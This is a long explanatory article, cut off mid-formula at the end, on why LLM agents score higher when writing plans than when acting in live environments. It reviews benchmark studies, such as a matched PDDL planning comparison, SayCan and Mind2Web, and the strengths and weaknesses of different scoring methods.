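# Planning and execution in LLM agent evaluation: why agents score higher on writing plans than on acting in live environments

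## What plan-only tests and live tests measure

A large language model (LLM) produces text. It becomes an agent when software, called the harness, connects it to an environment it can act on, such as a booking system, a website, a computer desktop or a simulated house. The harness gives the model the task, passes the model's commands to the environment, and returns the results as text for the model to read. This cycle repeats until the agent stops or the harness stops it.

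Agents are commonly tested in two ways. In a plan-only test, the agent returns a plan or some other structured answer without acting in any environment. In a live test, the agent's actions change the state of a running system, real or simulated, and the agent sees the results before it acts again. Agents often, but not always, score higher on plan-only tests. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) found that GPT-4o solved at most 77.5% of 40 solvable planning problems by writing plans and at most 40% by acting.

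| | Plan-only test | Live test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What goes in | The task, usually with a list of permitted actions and sometimes with a description of the starting situation | The task and the permitted actions, then new observations as the agent acts |
| What comes out | One complete answer | A series of actions, each of which can depend on earlier results |
| What the grader checks | The answer itself, for example against a recorded solution or a formal model of the task | Usually the state in which the agent leaves the environment, sometimes also the record of how it got there |

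The smallest plan-only tests require a single step. One example appears in Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a partial port of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can call software tools correctly. A user has a die that lands on six 60% of the time and wants to know the odds of exactly five sixes in twenty rolls. The model receives this question and a description of a function that computes such probabilities. The expected answer is the call `calc_binomial_probability(n=20, k=5, p=0.6)`. After the model has finished, a grader may run the call to compare results.

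A plan-only test remains plan-only however much the system thinks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues define an agent by its interaction history, meaning the calls it has made to its environment and the observations it has received. A system that writes four drafts and criticises each one adds nothing to that history, so it is still taking a plan-only test.

### One flight change, twice

Take an invented case. A customer has a seat on the 08:05 from Lisbon to Frankfurt on Tuesday 15 December, and she asks an airline's agent to move her to the first flight after noon. In the plan-only version, the agent receives her request and a list of the actions that the booking system offers. It answers:

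```
[
  {"step": 1, "action": "find_booking",      "reference": "QX7L2M"},
  {"step": 2, "action": "search_flights",    "from": "LIS", "to": "FRA",

"date": "2026-12-15", "after": "12:00"},
  {"step": 3, "action": "hold_seat",         "flight": "earliest from step 2"},
  {"step": 4, "action": "exchange_ticket",   "booking": "from step 1",

"flight": "earliest from step 2"},
  {"step": 5, "action": "send_confirmation", "booking": "from step 1"}
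]
```

This is a good plan, and an experienced clerk would probably approve it, but steps 3 and 4 refer to a flight that nobody has looked up yet.

In a live test, the same agent has access to the booking system or a working copy of it. The lookup returns two records, one for the outbound flight and one for the return, and the agent has to choose the right one using internal numbers that the customer has never seen. The search finds departures at 13:40 and 16:20, with one seat left on the earlier flight. By the time the agent tries to hold that seat, someone else has bought it, so the agent must switch to the 16:20 or go back to the customer. If she accepts the later flight, the agent holds a seat and sends the exchange, but the call times out. The ticket may or may not have changed, and sending the exchange again could charge her twice. The agent should look up the booking again and, if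 the exchange went through, send the confirmation and stop.

The plan did not have to deal with any of the following:

- observations, which the agent has to read correctly, but which also give it a chance to put a mistake right;
- concrete identifiers, because "earliest from step 2" has to become one flight number;
- a state that changes, through the agent's own actions and sometimes through other people's;
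- actions that the agent may be unable to take back, such as a charge to a card;
- the decision to stop, since stopping early leaves the job unfinished and carrying on may repeat it;
- machinery that can fail whatever the agent does, including the harness.

The two versions also differ in what counts as success. In evaluation guidance from January 2026, Anthropic separates the transcript of a run, which is the full record of outputs, tool calls and intermediate results, from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that her flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A plan-only test has no outcome in this sense.

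An agent in a live test normally has to plan as well as execute, so the live score does not measure execution alone, and a failed run does not by itself show which of the two went wrong. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as deciding what steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying those steps out. To measure execution separately, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, then counted errors in carrying it out.

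### How a sensible plan breaks at step two

The terms for describing such failures come from automated planning, a branch of AI older than language models. A state is a description of everything relevant at one moment, such as which seats are free, who has which ticket, and who has checked in. A precondition is something that must be true for an action to be possible. Each successful action produces a new state, which must meet the preconditions of the next action.

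Suppose the customer checked in online last night, and the airline's system doesn't allow ticket exchanges after check-in. The agent has chosen the 16:20 flight, and three actions remain.

| Action | Precondition | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Hold a seat on the 16:20 | The flight has a free seat | The system holds a seat |
| 2. Exchange the ticket | The agent holds a seat, and the passenger has not checked in | The system refuses, because she has checked in |
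| 3. Send the confirmation | The exchange is complete | The agent cannot properly get this far |

The plan fails because it lacks an action that undoes the check-in, although each step is reasonable and the order is right. Adding that action before the exchange makes the plan valid, because every step is then possible and the customer ends up on the 16:20. An executable plan only needs each action to be possible when its turn comes, whether or not the plan reaches the goal. For example, a plan that only holds a seat is executable, but it leaves the customer on the 08:05.

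Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues state this formally. Let γ(*s*, *a*) be the state that follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, undefined if the preconditions of *a* do not hold in *s*. A plan *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ that starts in state *s*₀ is executable if every state *s*ᵢ = γ(*s*ᵢ₋₁, *a*ᵢ) is defined. It is valid if it is executable and its last state is a goal state. To check step 4, a checker therefore has to work out the state that steps 1 to 3 produce.

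These definitions don't require the agent to act. Someone who has written a formal model of the task can run a finished plan through a validator, a program that checks each precondition and then the goal, so a plan-only test can be strict about preconditions. Whether the test is fair depends on how much the agent knew. If the task description mentioned the check-in, the agent overlooked it. Otherwise, the agent could at best have guessed, whereas in a live test it could have looked.

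Test designers also decide what happens when a step fails. In the live version of their test, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues separated calls that inspect the state from calls that change it. A malformed call, such as one with an unknown object name, returned an error. An action whose preconditions did not hold ended the run, on the grounds that it could be unsafe or illegal in a deployed system. Many real booking systems would refuse an invalid exchange and let the agent try something else. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that a more forgiving rule would favour the acting agents, so the 40% score reflects a strict rule.

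### Household plans and a kitchen robot

In 2022, when language models were only starting to direct agents, *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues) scored plans separately for executability and correctness. It asked models for step-by-step plans for 88 household tasks, such as getting a glass of milk, in VirtualHome, a simulated house with 42 kinds of action. A plan counted as executable if the simulator could parse it and no step broke the house's common-sense constraints, such as having to open the fridge before taking milk out. For correctness, ten people per model judged whether the steps would complete each task. The models saw nothing of the house and got no feedback, so this was a plan-only test, even though a simulator checked executability.

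The judges accepted 77.86% of the plans from GPT-3, the largest model in the study at 175 billion parameters, but only 7.79% of its plans were executable. It wrote fluent instructions in words the simulator did not recognise, or left out steps a human reader would fill in. The much smaller GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 39.40% executability, but most of the executable plans from small models ignored the task and repeated the worked example in the prompt.

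Huang and colleagues then had software replace each step with the closest action the simulator supported, and gave the model a more relevant example. GPT-3's executability rose to 73.05%, while its correctness fell to 66.13%. Some of the drop in correctness came from steps such as brushing teeth "with toothbrush and toothpaste", which do not fit into one supported action.

The human-written plans in the same study help interpret these numbers. People wrote them in an interface that enforced the simulator's syntax and vocabulary. All of them were executable, but only 65.91% counted as correct, meaning that at least 70% of the judges approved them. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to VirtualHome, which lacks some of the actions the tasks call for. "Correct" in this study therefore means that people reading the plan found it convincing and complete. This measure is weaker evidence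 than a validator's finding that a plan reaches the goal, and it can penalise a plan for the limits of the environment.

A few months later, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) reported separate planning and execution scores for a physical robot. Its system, SayCan, chose one skill at a time from a fixed list. For each skill, it multiplied the probability the language model PaLM gave that the skill was a useful next step by a learned estimate of whether the robot could manage it from its current position. The robot performed the skill with the highest product, and the process repeated.

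Three raters then judged, for each of 101 instructions, whether the system had chosen the right skills, regardless of whether the robot managed them, and whether the robot had done what the person asked. By majority vote, the system planned successfully 84% of the time and executed successfully 74% of the time in the mock kitchen where the robot had learned its skills. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. The gap was widest when Ahn and colleagues added drawers. Over 21 requests, the system planned correctly every time but succeeded in 33%, because the robot's control software failed when it had to chain the movements together.

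In the drawer result, PaLM chose correctly and the arm failed, so the language model does not cause every gap between planning and execution. The result is also not quite a comparison between a plan-only test and a live one, because the system picked its skills during the run instead of writing a plan beforehand. Those choices already relied on estimates of what the robot could do, and without the estimates, planning success in the mock kitchen dropped from 84% to 67%.

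### What "live" means on a leaderboard

Published benchmarks use the word "live" in several ways, some of which don't match the distinction between planning and acting. The broadest use covers any environment that responds to the agent, including a simulator. Many researchers who test web agents use the word more narrowly. *WebArena*, for example, lets agents click through working replicas of websites, but *WebRetriever* (2026) classes it as offline, and *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) similarly distinguishes sandboxed sites from the real internet. For comparing plans with actions, a test on replicas counts as live because the agent still changes the state of the site and sees the consequences.

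Real websites have problems that a replica can avoid. Their state changes from day to day, which makes comparisons between agents hard to reproduce, according to *Fara-1.5* (2026). *TimeWarp* (2026) adds that a change in a site's data can make the recorded answer wrong, and that bot defences such as CAPTCHAs interfere with automated runs. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that failures on real websites conflate the agent's limitations with the site's restrictions.

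Even a test on a real website may not let the agent do everything it could in production, where its actions spend money and change people's travel. One test in *Fara-1.5* asks agents to shop online and counts stopping before the purchase as success when finishing would require personal details the agent does not have. An agent tested that way on the flight change might find the 16:20 flight and fill in the form without exchanging a ticket.

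The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard uses "live" in a different sense. Its "Live" category contains prompts contributed by users rather than written by experts for the test. The documentation for Gorilla's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* titles the release "Enterprise and OSS-contributed Live Data" (OSS is open-source software) and lists the Live categories as single-turn. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) likewise describes the group as user-contributed samples in the same categories as the "Non-Live" group. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced the usual scoring method in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*. It compares the structure of the model's call with that of an acceptable one and doesn't require any system to run, so a high Live score is a plan-only result.

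The same leaderboard also tests acting, in a category called "multi-turn". According to *RC-GRPO* (2026), the agent works through several steps in simulated systems, such as a file system and a support desk, whose state changes as it goes. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), which lists the Live scores under the heading "offline groups", reports that one fine-tuned model scored 76.5% on Live and 26.6% on multi-turn. The tasks differ, so these two scores do not measure the gap between planning and acting. The 76.5% is also not the model's success rate in a running system.

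## The same tasks tested with and without a live environment

Scores from two different benchmarks, or from two parts of one benchmark, cannot show how much acting lowers an agent's score. On the current version of the Berkeley leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.5 scored roughly 89% on "Non-Live" single-turn calls and 68.38% on multi-turn tasks, according to Bhavsar's *Evaluating AI Agents on Tool Calling and Planning*. Acting may account for part of that 20-point difference, but that part cannot be measured because the two categories contain different tasks. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit that includes the benchmark, lists single-turn sets for Python, Java and JavaScript calls and for making several calls at once, separately from the multi-turn sets. The two categories are also scored differently, because the method of Patil and colleagues can pass a single-turn call on its structure alone.

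Difficulty alone can move a score by much more than 20 points. Every version of Terminal-Bench is a live test in which agents do jobs at a command line. In Terminal-Bench's own comparison, Claude Fable 5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, passed 83.8% of the tasks in version 2.1 and 33.8% in version 3.0, a difference of 50 points. Its maintainers now treat any change to the tasks or the computing resources as a reason to rerun every model.

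A matched comparison avoids this by using the same starting situation, goal, permitted actions and rule for success in both versions of a task, but letting the agent act in only one.

### Fifty planning problems in two versions

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built a matched comparison using 50 planning problems, ten in each of five domains. Three domains are standard in planning research. In Blocksworld an arm restacks blocks, in Gripper a robot carries balls between rooms, and in Logistics trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. Models may have seen published solutions to such problems, so the researchers replaced the object names with random strings. They wrote the other two domains themselves. LoadBalancing involves moving traffic between servers, and Hospital involves moving patients between beds. Each domain has eight solvable problems and two that no plan can solve. The shortest solution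 to each solvable problem takes between 2 and 63 actions.

Every problem has a formal model, written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), that defines the preconditions and effects of each action. The agent never sees this model and works from English text instead. For the plan-only version, GPT-5 wrote that text from the formal model, and the researchers checked it by hand. Both versions apply identical rules because they use the same validator, VAL, which checks finished plans in the plan-only version and each action as it arrives in the live environment.

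The first LoadBalancing problem shows how this works. Two servers, s1 and s2, each handle one bucket of traffic, b1 and b2. A third bucket, b3, has no server yet. The goal is to have all three buckets on s1 and to switch s2 off, which the rules allow only when s2 has no load. The shortest solution takes four actions:

1. unassign b2 from s2
2. assign b2 to s1
3. assign b3 to s1
4. power off s2

In the plan-only version, GPT-4o read the rules and the starting situation and returned exactly these four steps. In the live version, it had nine tools, seven of which only return information, such as an overview of the task or the current state. The other two are `act`, which carries out one action, and `submit`, which ends the run with a claim that the goal has been reached or is impossible to reach. GPT-4o also solved the live version, using eight tool calls, four of which were actions. If it had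 started by powering off s2, the run would have ended immediately, because s2 was still handling b2.

The study used four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. In the plan-only version, each model wrote plans under six prompting strategies:

- Direct prompting asks for the plan in a single call.
- Chain-of-thought has the model reason in free text first.
- Plan-and-Solve begins with a sketch of subgoals.
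- Step-Back begins with a list of constraints.
- Self-Refine alternates drafts with criticism of their form.
- Tree of Thoughts searches over partial plans and scores them.

In the live version, each model ran under three agent architectures. ReAct, the simplest, alternates a short reasoning step with one tool call. Reflexion adds a memory of lessons, generated by a second prompt whenever a call is malformed. Critic uses a separate call to the same model to approve or reject each action before it runs. Each model ran once with each method on all 50 problems, for a total of 1,200 plan-only runs and 600 live runs.

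### Scores on the solvable problems

The table gives the share of the 40 solvable problems that each model solved.

| Model | Direct prompting (plan-only) | ReAct (live) | Best plan-only strategy | Best live architecture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 40.0% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 32.5% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 12.5% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
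| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |

In the most striking comparison, GPT-4o solved 31 of 40 problems with chain-of-thought and 16 of 40 with ReAct. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the live agents because chain-of-thought was the best of six methods tested without a live environment, while ReAct was the best of three tested with one. The top score among more methods is more likely to be inflated by luck.

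Comparing direct prompting with ReAct is fairer, since each is the simplest method on its side and the researchers had designated both as baselines. Direct prompting scored higher by 17.5 points for GPT-4o, 12.5 for each Gemini model, and 5 (two problems) for GPT-4o-mini. Across the four models, direct prompting solved 56 of 160 and ReAct solved 37.

Even ReAct and direct prompting are not perfectly matched, because ReAct has the model write out some reasoning before each call and direct prompting asks for none. Chain-of-thought is arguably the closer counterpart to ReAct, and with that comparison the gap widens again, to 37.5 points for GPT-4o and 30 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on the plan-only method, although its direction is the same, at least between these baselines.

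Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran significance tests on the differences between prompting strategies and between architectures, but not on the gap between planning and acting. They give 95% intervals for the best planning result (65–90%) and the best acting result (25–55%), which do not overlap. Pooled over models and methods, live scores were lower than planning scores in all five domains, with the smallest gap in Gripper (9 points) and the largest in Blocksworld (23 points). Live scores were also lower in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and domain. On five of the 40 problems, however, a larger share of live runs than plan-only runs succeeded.

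The models did worse when acting, even though a ReAct run used about 25,600 tokens on average, roughly 17 times as many as a direct prompt (about 1,500).

### Why a live agent could always have matched the plan

A lower live score would be unsurprising if the live version were harder. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that it isn't, by showing how to turn any plan-only system into a live agent that does at least as well. The agent proceeds as follows:

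1. It makes four information calls, for the task overview, the list of objects, the list of actions with their rules, and the current state. Together, these determine the description that the plan-only system would have received.
2. It runs the plan-only system on that description, without touching the environment, and obtains a plan of *n* actions.
3. It sends the *n* actions one after another and ignores whatever comes back.
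4. It submits.

The live environment starts in the state that the validator assumes, and an action taken in a given state always has the same effect. So if the validator would accept the plan, every action in it is also possible in the live run, and the run ends in a goal state. If the validator would reject the plan, the plan-only system scores zero, so the copying agent cannot score lower. If the plan-only system correctly answers that the problem is unsolvable, the agent submits the same answer and gets the same credit.

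The agent could still run out of calls. Copying takes 4 + *n* + 1 calls, so the proof requires 5 + *n* ≤ *K*, where *K* is the number of calls the environment permits. For solvable problems, *K* is 20 or three times the length of the shortest solution, whichever is larger. In the server example, *K* is 20 and copying the four-step plan takes 9 calls. The longest Logistics problem needs 63 actions, so *K* is 189, and copying its shortest solution takes 68 calls. Every successful plan in the study fitted within the limit.

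GPT-4o's 31 valid plans would therefore also have scored 31 out of 40 in the live environment if software had simply executed their steps, so the environment itself did not cause the drop to 16. The researchers attribute the drop to how the architecture presents the task to the model, what the agent chooses to look up, and when it commits to an action.

This conclusion applies to the model and its harness together. The live instructions told the models to propose one action at a time and never asked for a complete plan first, so the evidence cannot show whether the models are bad at acting or the harness discourages planning.

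The proof also assumes that the agent can learn everything relevant before it acts, that actions have fixed effects, and that nobody else changes the state. Many live systems don't meet these conditions. In the flight example, another customer took the last seat while the agent was working. An agent that copied a plan there could fail even if the plan was perfect when written, so a lower live score on a real booking site may well be caused by the environment.

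### How the live runs failed

Impossible actions account for 84% of the failed live runs on solvable problems, and 89% of the failed plans in the plan-only runs also contain an impossible action. These models overlooked preconditions both when writing plans and when acting.

Averaged over the four models, the direct prompting baseline produced executable plans for 41.9% of the solvable problems and valid plans for 35.0%. When the models acted using the ReAct baseline, they took only possible actions in 33.1% of runs and succeeded in 23.1%. Lower executability therefore accounts for about 9 points of the 12-point drop in success. The other 3 come from runs in which the models took only possible actions and still failed. ReAct ran out of calls in 0.6% of its runs on solvable problems, so in nearly all of these failures the model stopped without reaching the goal.

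GPT-4o-mini departs from this pattern. Its executability rose from 12.5% with direct prompting to 20.0% with ReAct, but its success rate fell from 12.5% to 7.5%. More of its runs therefore contained only executable actions but still missed the goal.

Unlike a plan-only system, a live agent can query the current state before each action. The instructions advised the models to do this whenever they were unsure, but they rarely did. Only 7.3% of actions followed a state query made since the previous action. The average run contained 5.8 actions and 0.5 state queries, and in 58% of runs with at least one action, the agent never queried the state.

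Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues argue that this explains why the agents gained nothing from being able to observe the environment, but not why they did worse than plan-only systems, which cannot observe it. They suspect overconfident commitment, in which the agents act before they have a complete plan and rely on beliefs about the state that they seldom check.

This is plausible, but the argument omits one difference between the two versions. A plan-only system is given the starting state in its prompt. A live agent that asks for the task overview gets only a summary of that state and needs a separate query for the full version. If it skips that query, it may know less than the plan-only system before its first action. The summary in the server example leaves out nothing important, so any effect would probably be larger on problems with many objects.

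Two runs that the study did not include could help distinguish between these explanations. The first would add only the full description to the live agent's prompt. The second would also add an instruction to write a complete plan before the first action. In the study, the acting model received the same instructions in all three architectures.

Telling an agent to plan first might not be enough, since an agent can depart from its own plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) distinguishes between straying from a plan and following a plan that suits the task badly. In that study, the model declares one of four planning modes, such as a fixed plan or a search, and the system passes the task to an executor built for that mode. This substantially reduced the mismatch between declared and executed plans. However, the models still did not reliably choose the best mode, which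 varied with the task. Search worked best in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulator, while hierarchical planning worked best on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks.

In the October 2026 study, neither of the two more elaborate architectures, Reflexion and Critic, beat ReAct with any model. The critic read the same history as the agent and could not query the state itself, so it had no better basis for spotting an impossible action. Its rejections also used up calls, and 15.0% of the Critic runs on solvable problems ended because the agent had none left.

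On the ten unsolvable problems, the models scored almost the same with and without a live environment. They recognised that a problem was unsolvable in 22 of 240 plan-only runs (9.2%) and 10 of 120 live runs (8.3%). On the solvable problems, they wrongly claimed that there was no solution in only one of 1,440 runs.

### How far the result extends

The rule that an impossible action ends the run probably matters most. A plan with one impossible step fails too, but a plan-only system has already finished when the validator finds the mistake, while a live agent could use an error message to try something else. Under each architecture, 66–68% of live runs on solvable problems ended with an impossible action, so a softer rule that let agents continue might shrink the gap or even reverse it. The researchers concede that such a rule would favour live agents but leave open whether the agents would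 recover, and nobody has run these problems under it.

The study is also small. Each model ran once per method and problem, with its output made as repeatable as the provider's system allowed, so the intervals reflect variation between problems, not between repeated runs. With 40 problems, a difference between two prompting strategies had to be at least 25 points to remain significant after the researchers' statistical correction. GPT-4o-mini's two-problem gap could easily disappear on a second run. The consistent direction of the results across models and domains is stronger evidence than any single figure.

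The models all date from 2024 or early 2025. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose models without training for long reasoning, because the prompting strategies were designed for such models, and they note that reasoning models may behave differently. A reasoning model may work out a whole plan before its first action, even when the instructions ask for one action at a time. If premature commitment causes the gap, such a model should show a smaller gap.

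### TravelPlanner and AutoPlanBench

Older benchmarks also offered tasks in two versions, though the versions separate somewhat different abilities. *TravelPlanner* (2024) tests whether agents can write travel itineraries that respect a user's constraints. In two-stage mode, the agent uses search tools to collect information about destinations, restaurants and so on, then writes the itinerary. In sole-planning mode, the agent receives the necessary information at the start and only has to write the itinerary. The test set has 1,000 requests, and both modes use the same measures: whether the agent delivers a plan, whether the plan respects common sense and the user's hard constraints, and whether it passes overall.

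In two-stage mode, the agent looks things up but books nothing, and its searches don't change what later searches will find, so this is not a live test in the sense used here. A difference in scores between the modes reflects the added difficulty of gathering information. It also reflects some help with the plan itself, because sole-planning mode takes the destination cities from plans that people wrote, while an agent in two-stage mode has to choose the cities as well as find the restaurants.

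Later studies have kept the distinction but don't always test both modes. *IMAGINE* (2025) tests models, including DeepSeek-R1, only on sole-planning. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) tests both modes, but its baselines use a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

AutoPlanBench comes closer to comparing planning with acting. *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning* (2023) introduced software that turns formal planning problems into English prompts, and found that these prompts worked about as well as earlier handwritten ones. It then compared four ways of using a model on the problems. The model either wrote a whole plan or chose one action at a time, in each case with or without a reasoning step.

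This design addresses the mismatch between direct prompting and ReAct by letting researchers compare whole plans with step-by-step choices while holding the use of reasoning constant. It is a more limited test of looking before acting. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues set out to measure that, and they cite this work as the closest earlier study.

### Current models

No matched comparison of planning and acting had been found by early December 2026 for Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The gap measured on GPT-4o could be smaller or absent in these models, and there is no good basis for estimating its size.

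Planning has improved. Bhavsar reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 problems from the International Planning Competition, against 234 for the strongest conventional planning program in the comparison. A model that strong would probably solve most of the October 2026 study's 40 problems by writing plans. A new comparison would therefore need harder problems, because a real difference might not show if both scores were near 100%.

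Current agents have only live scores, which show how well they act but not how much lower they score than when they only write plans. OSWorld 2.0 sets 108 long tasks on computer desktops and websites. Epoch AI reports the share of tasks on which agents pass every checkpoint, and leading models manage around 20%, according to Bhavsar. On the 66 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 64.1%. On version 4.1, which keeps the tasks but updates the programs that check them, Snorkel AI lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 65.8%.

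## How plans and live runs are scored

In the October 2026 study of planning problems, the same validator graded the plans and the live runs, so differences in grading cannot explain the gap between their scores. Most other comparisons score plans and live runs by different rules, which can account for part of the gap. Changing a rule can even make live runs score higher than plans.

Testers mainly use four methods. Exact matching compares the agent's steps with a reference plan, usually one recorded from a person. An LLM judge is a language model that reads a plan or the record of a run and decides whether it is good enough. A validator checks every action and the goal against a formal model of the task. A final-state check uses only the state of the environment after the run, such as which flight the database lists for the customer.

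| Method | What counts as success | What it can wrongly accept | What it can wrongly reject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | Every step equals the recorded one | A recorded solution that no longer works | Any other correct solution |
| LLM judge | The judge finds the plan or run satisfactory | A fluent plan with an impossible step | A correct answer in unexpected wording |
| Validator | Every action is possible and the goal is reached, according to the formal model | A plan that breaks a rule missing from the model | A workable action missing from the model |
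| Final-state check | The environment ends in the required state | A run that broke the rules on the way | A legitimate result that the tester did not foresee |

### One plan under four rules

Take again the customer who wants to move to the 16:20 but has already checked in for the 08:05, so the booking system refuses to exchange her ticket. An agent writes this plan:

1. Cancel the check-in
2. Hold a seat on the 16:20
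3. Exchange the ticket
4. Send the confirmation

The agent's plan works, but it fails an exact match because the clerk who recorded the reference plan held the seat before cancelling the check-in. A judge would probably pass it, and so would a validator. To check the final state, software has to carry out the four steps in a copy of the booking system. The customer ends up on the 16:20, so the plan passes.

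Two variations show further differences between the methods. In the first, the agent forgets to cancel the check-in. In the second, the agent writes the same four steps, but its plan omits the airline's requirement that staff get the customer's agreement to a €60 fee before any exchange.

| | Plan as written | Check-in not cancelled | Fee not mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct verdict | Pass | Fail | Fail |
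| Exact match | Fail | Fail | Fail, but only because of the order |
| LLM judge | Probably pass | May pass, if the judge overlooks the check-in | Depends on whether the judge knows the fee rule |
| Validator | Pass | Fail at the exchange | Pass, unless the formal model includes the fee rule |
| Final-state check | Pass | Fail, as she is still on the 08:05 | Pass |

The validator does best here, but someone has to write its formal model, and the agent can break any rule they leave out without penalty. A model that is too narrow can instead reject valid plans. In the 2022 household study, the simulator rejected many of GPT-3's plans partly because their wording did not match what it accepted.

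### Several plans can be right

Exact matching is common in tests of web agents because it doesn't need a working website. Mind2Web, for example, contains recordings of people completing over 2,000 tasks on 137 websites. In the plan-only version, the agent sees a saved page from a recording and predicts the next action. It then sees the next recorded page, whatever it predicted. A step counts as correct if the agent picks the same page element and operation as in the recording, and a task counts as correct only if every step is correct.

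This rule heavily penalizes long tasks. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but its correct action matches the recorded one only 80% of the time. On a seven-step task, which is typical of Mind2Web, it would match the whole recording, and so get credit, with probability 0.8⁷, or about 21%.

Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, tested agents on 90 Mind2Web tasks, first on the saved pages and then on the live websites. They updated dates and replaced tasks that no longer worked. On the live websites, a person watched each run and decided whether the agent had completed the task. Their agent, SeeAct, used GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, to describe the next action and then choose the matching page element from a list.

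| Agent | Plan-only, every step matches | Plan-only, at most one mismatch | Live |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FLAN-T5-XL | 4.4% | 24.4% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4 (text only) | 1.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| SeeAct | 3.3% | 12.2% | 37.8% |
| SeeAct, with people finding the page elements | 13.3% | 27.8% | 51.1% |

SeeAct matched the recording at every step on 3 of the 90 tasks but completed 34 of them live. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gap to tasks having more than one workable plan, while the recording contains only one. That must explain part of it, but a live agent can also see the results of its actions and correct mistakes. In one of their examples, GPT-4V noticed that a phone number was in the wrong format and started to correct it. We can't tell from the scores how much each explanation contributes. If people had judged whether each plan-only answer was workable, instead of comparing it with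 the recording, the remaining gap would have been closer to the effect of acting.

For FLAN-T5-XL, the direction of the gap depends on the rule. Its live score was higher than its plan-only score under the strict rule, but much lower than its plan-only score when one mismatch was allowed. The researchers had trained this fairly small model on Mind2Web recordings, so it had probably learned to choose what the recorded people chose. GPT-4, without that training, matched fewer individual steps in all three parts of the test but completed 12 tasks live, compared with 8 for FLAN-T5-XL.

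*WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) found a similar reversal on 40 Mind2Web tasks. MindAct, a system trained on the recordings, matched 44.3% of single steps, ahead of GPT-4 (28.4%) and GPT-3.5 (15.5%). On live websites, MindAct reached only 25.5% of the tasks' milestones, behind GPT-4 (41.1%) and GPT-3.5 (35.4%). MindAct completed three whole tasks live and the other two completed four each, so the milestones are better evidence than this tiny difference.

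Pan and colleagues call these milestones key nodes, meaning points that any successful route has to pass. Checking them is a compromise between matching every step and checking only the end. To find top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, an agent must reach the page of upcoming films, filter by genre and sort by popularity. It can reach the page through a search engine or the home page, and it can sort before it filters. The method doesn't suit every task. Of the 780 tasks they considered, Pan and colleagues dropped 142 because the task was ambiguous or its key nodes were hard to define. They dropped another 96 because the websites had changed so much in the year or so since Mind2Web's release that the tasks no longer applied.

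*A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (Sager, Meyer and colleagues, 2025) describes plan-only task success as a lower bound on live success. This holds under the strict rule if the website hasn't changed and the agent gives the same answers again, because an agent that matches every recorded step would follow the recorded route live and finish the task. It does not hold once the rule forgives a mismatch, as FLAN-T5-XL's fall from 24.4% to 8.9% shows. The survey's example is an agent whose success rose from 12% to 36% when tested online. That agent appears to be SeeAct, and the 12% appears to be its more lenient plan-only score, so the example adds no independent evidence.

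A newer comparison comes from Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UItron*, who tested agents on popular Chinese phone apps. All three live scores were higher than the corresponding plan-only scores:

| Agent | Plan-only, every step matches | Live |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 29.3% | 38.9% |
| UItron-7B | 40.5% | 44.4% |
| UItron-72B | 47.4% | 54.1% |

Zeng and colleagues credit the freedom to explore and to go back after a wrong step. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks in the table. The UItron models had extra reinforcement learning before the live test, so only UI-TARS-1.5-7B was the same model in both tests. The scoring also differed, with GPT-4o judging the live runs and exact matching deciding the plan-only score.

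The live test also left out 23 of the 109 tasks because of problems such as automatic logins. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had matched the recording on about 32 of the 109. If it had failed to match the recording on all 23 omitted tasks, its plan-only score on the other 86 would have been 37%, nearly the same as its live score. That is an extreme case, but the choice of tasks could easily explain some of the 9.6-point rise.

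### When step matching predicts live success

Plan-only tests are cheap to run and easy to repeat, so researchers would like to use them to predict live success. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Libra*, prove a result about when this works for agents that operate screens:

*J* ≥ 1 − *H* × *C* × (1 − *M* − *η*)

- *J* is the probability that the agent completes a live task within *H* steps.
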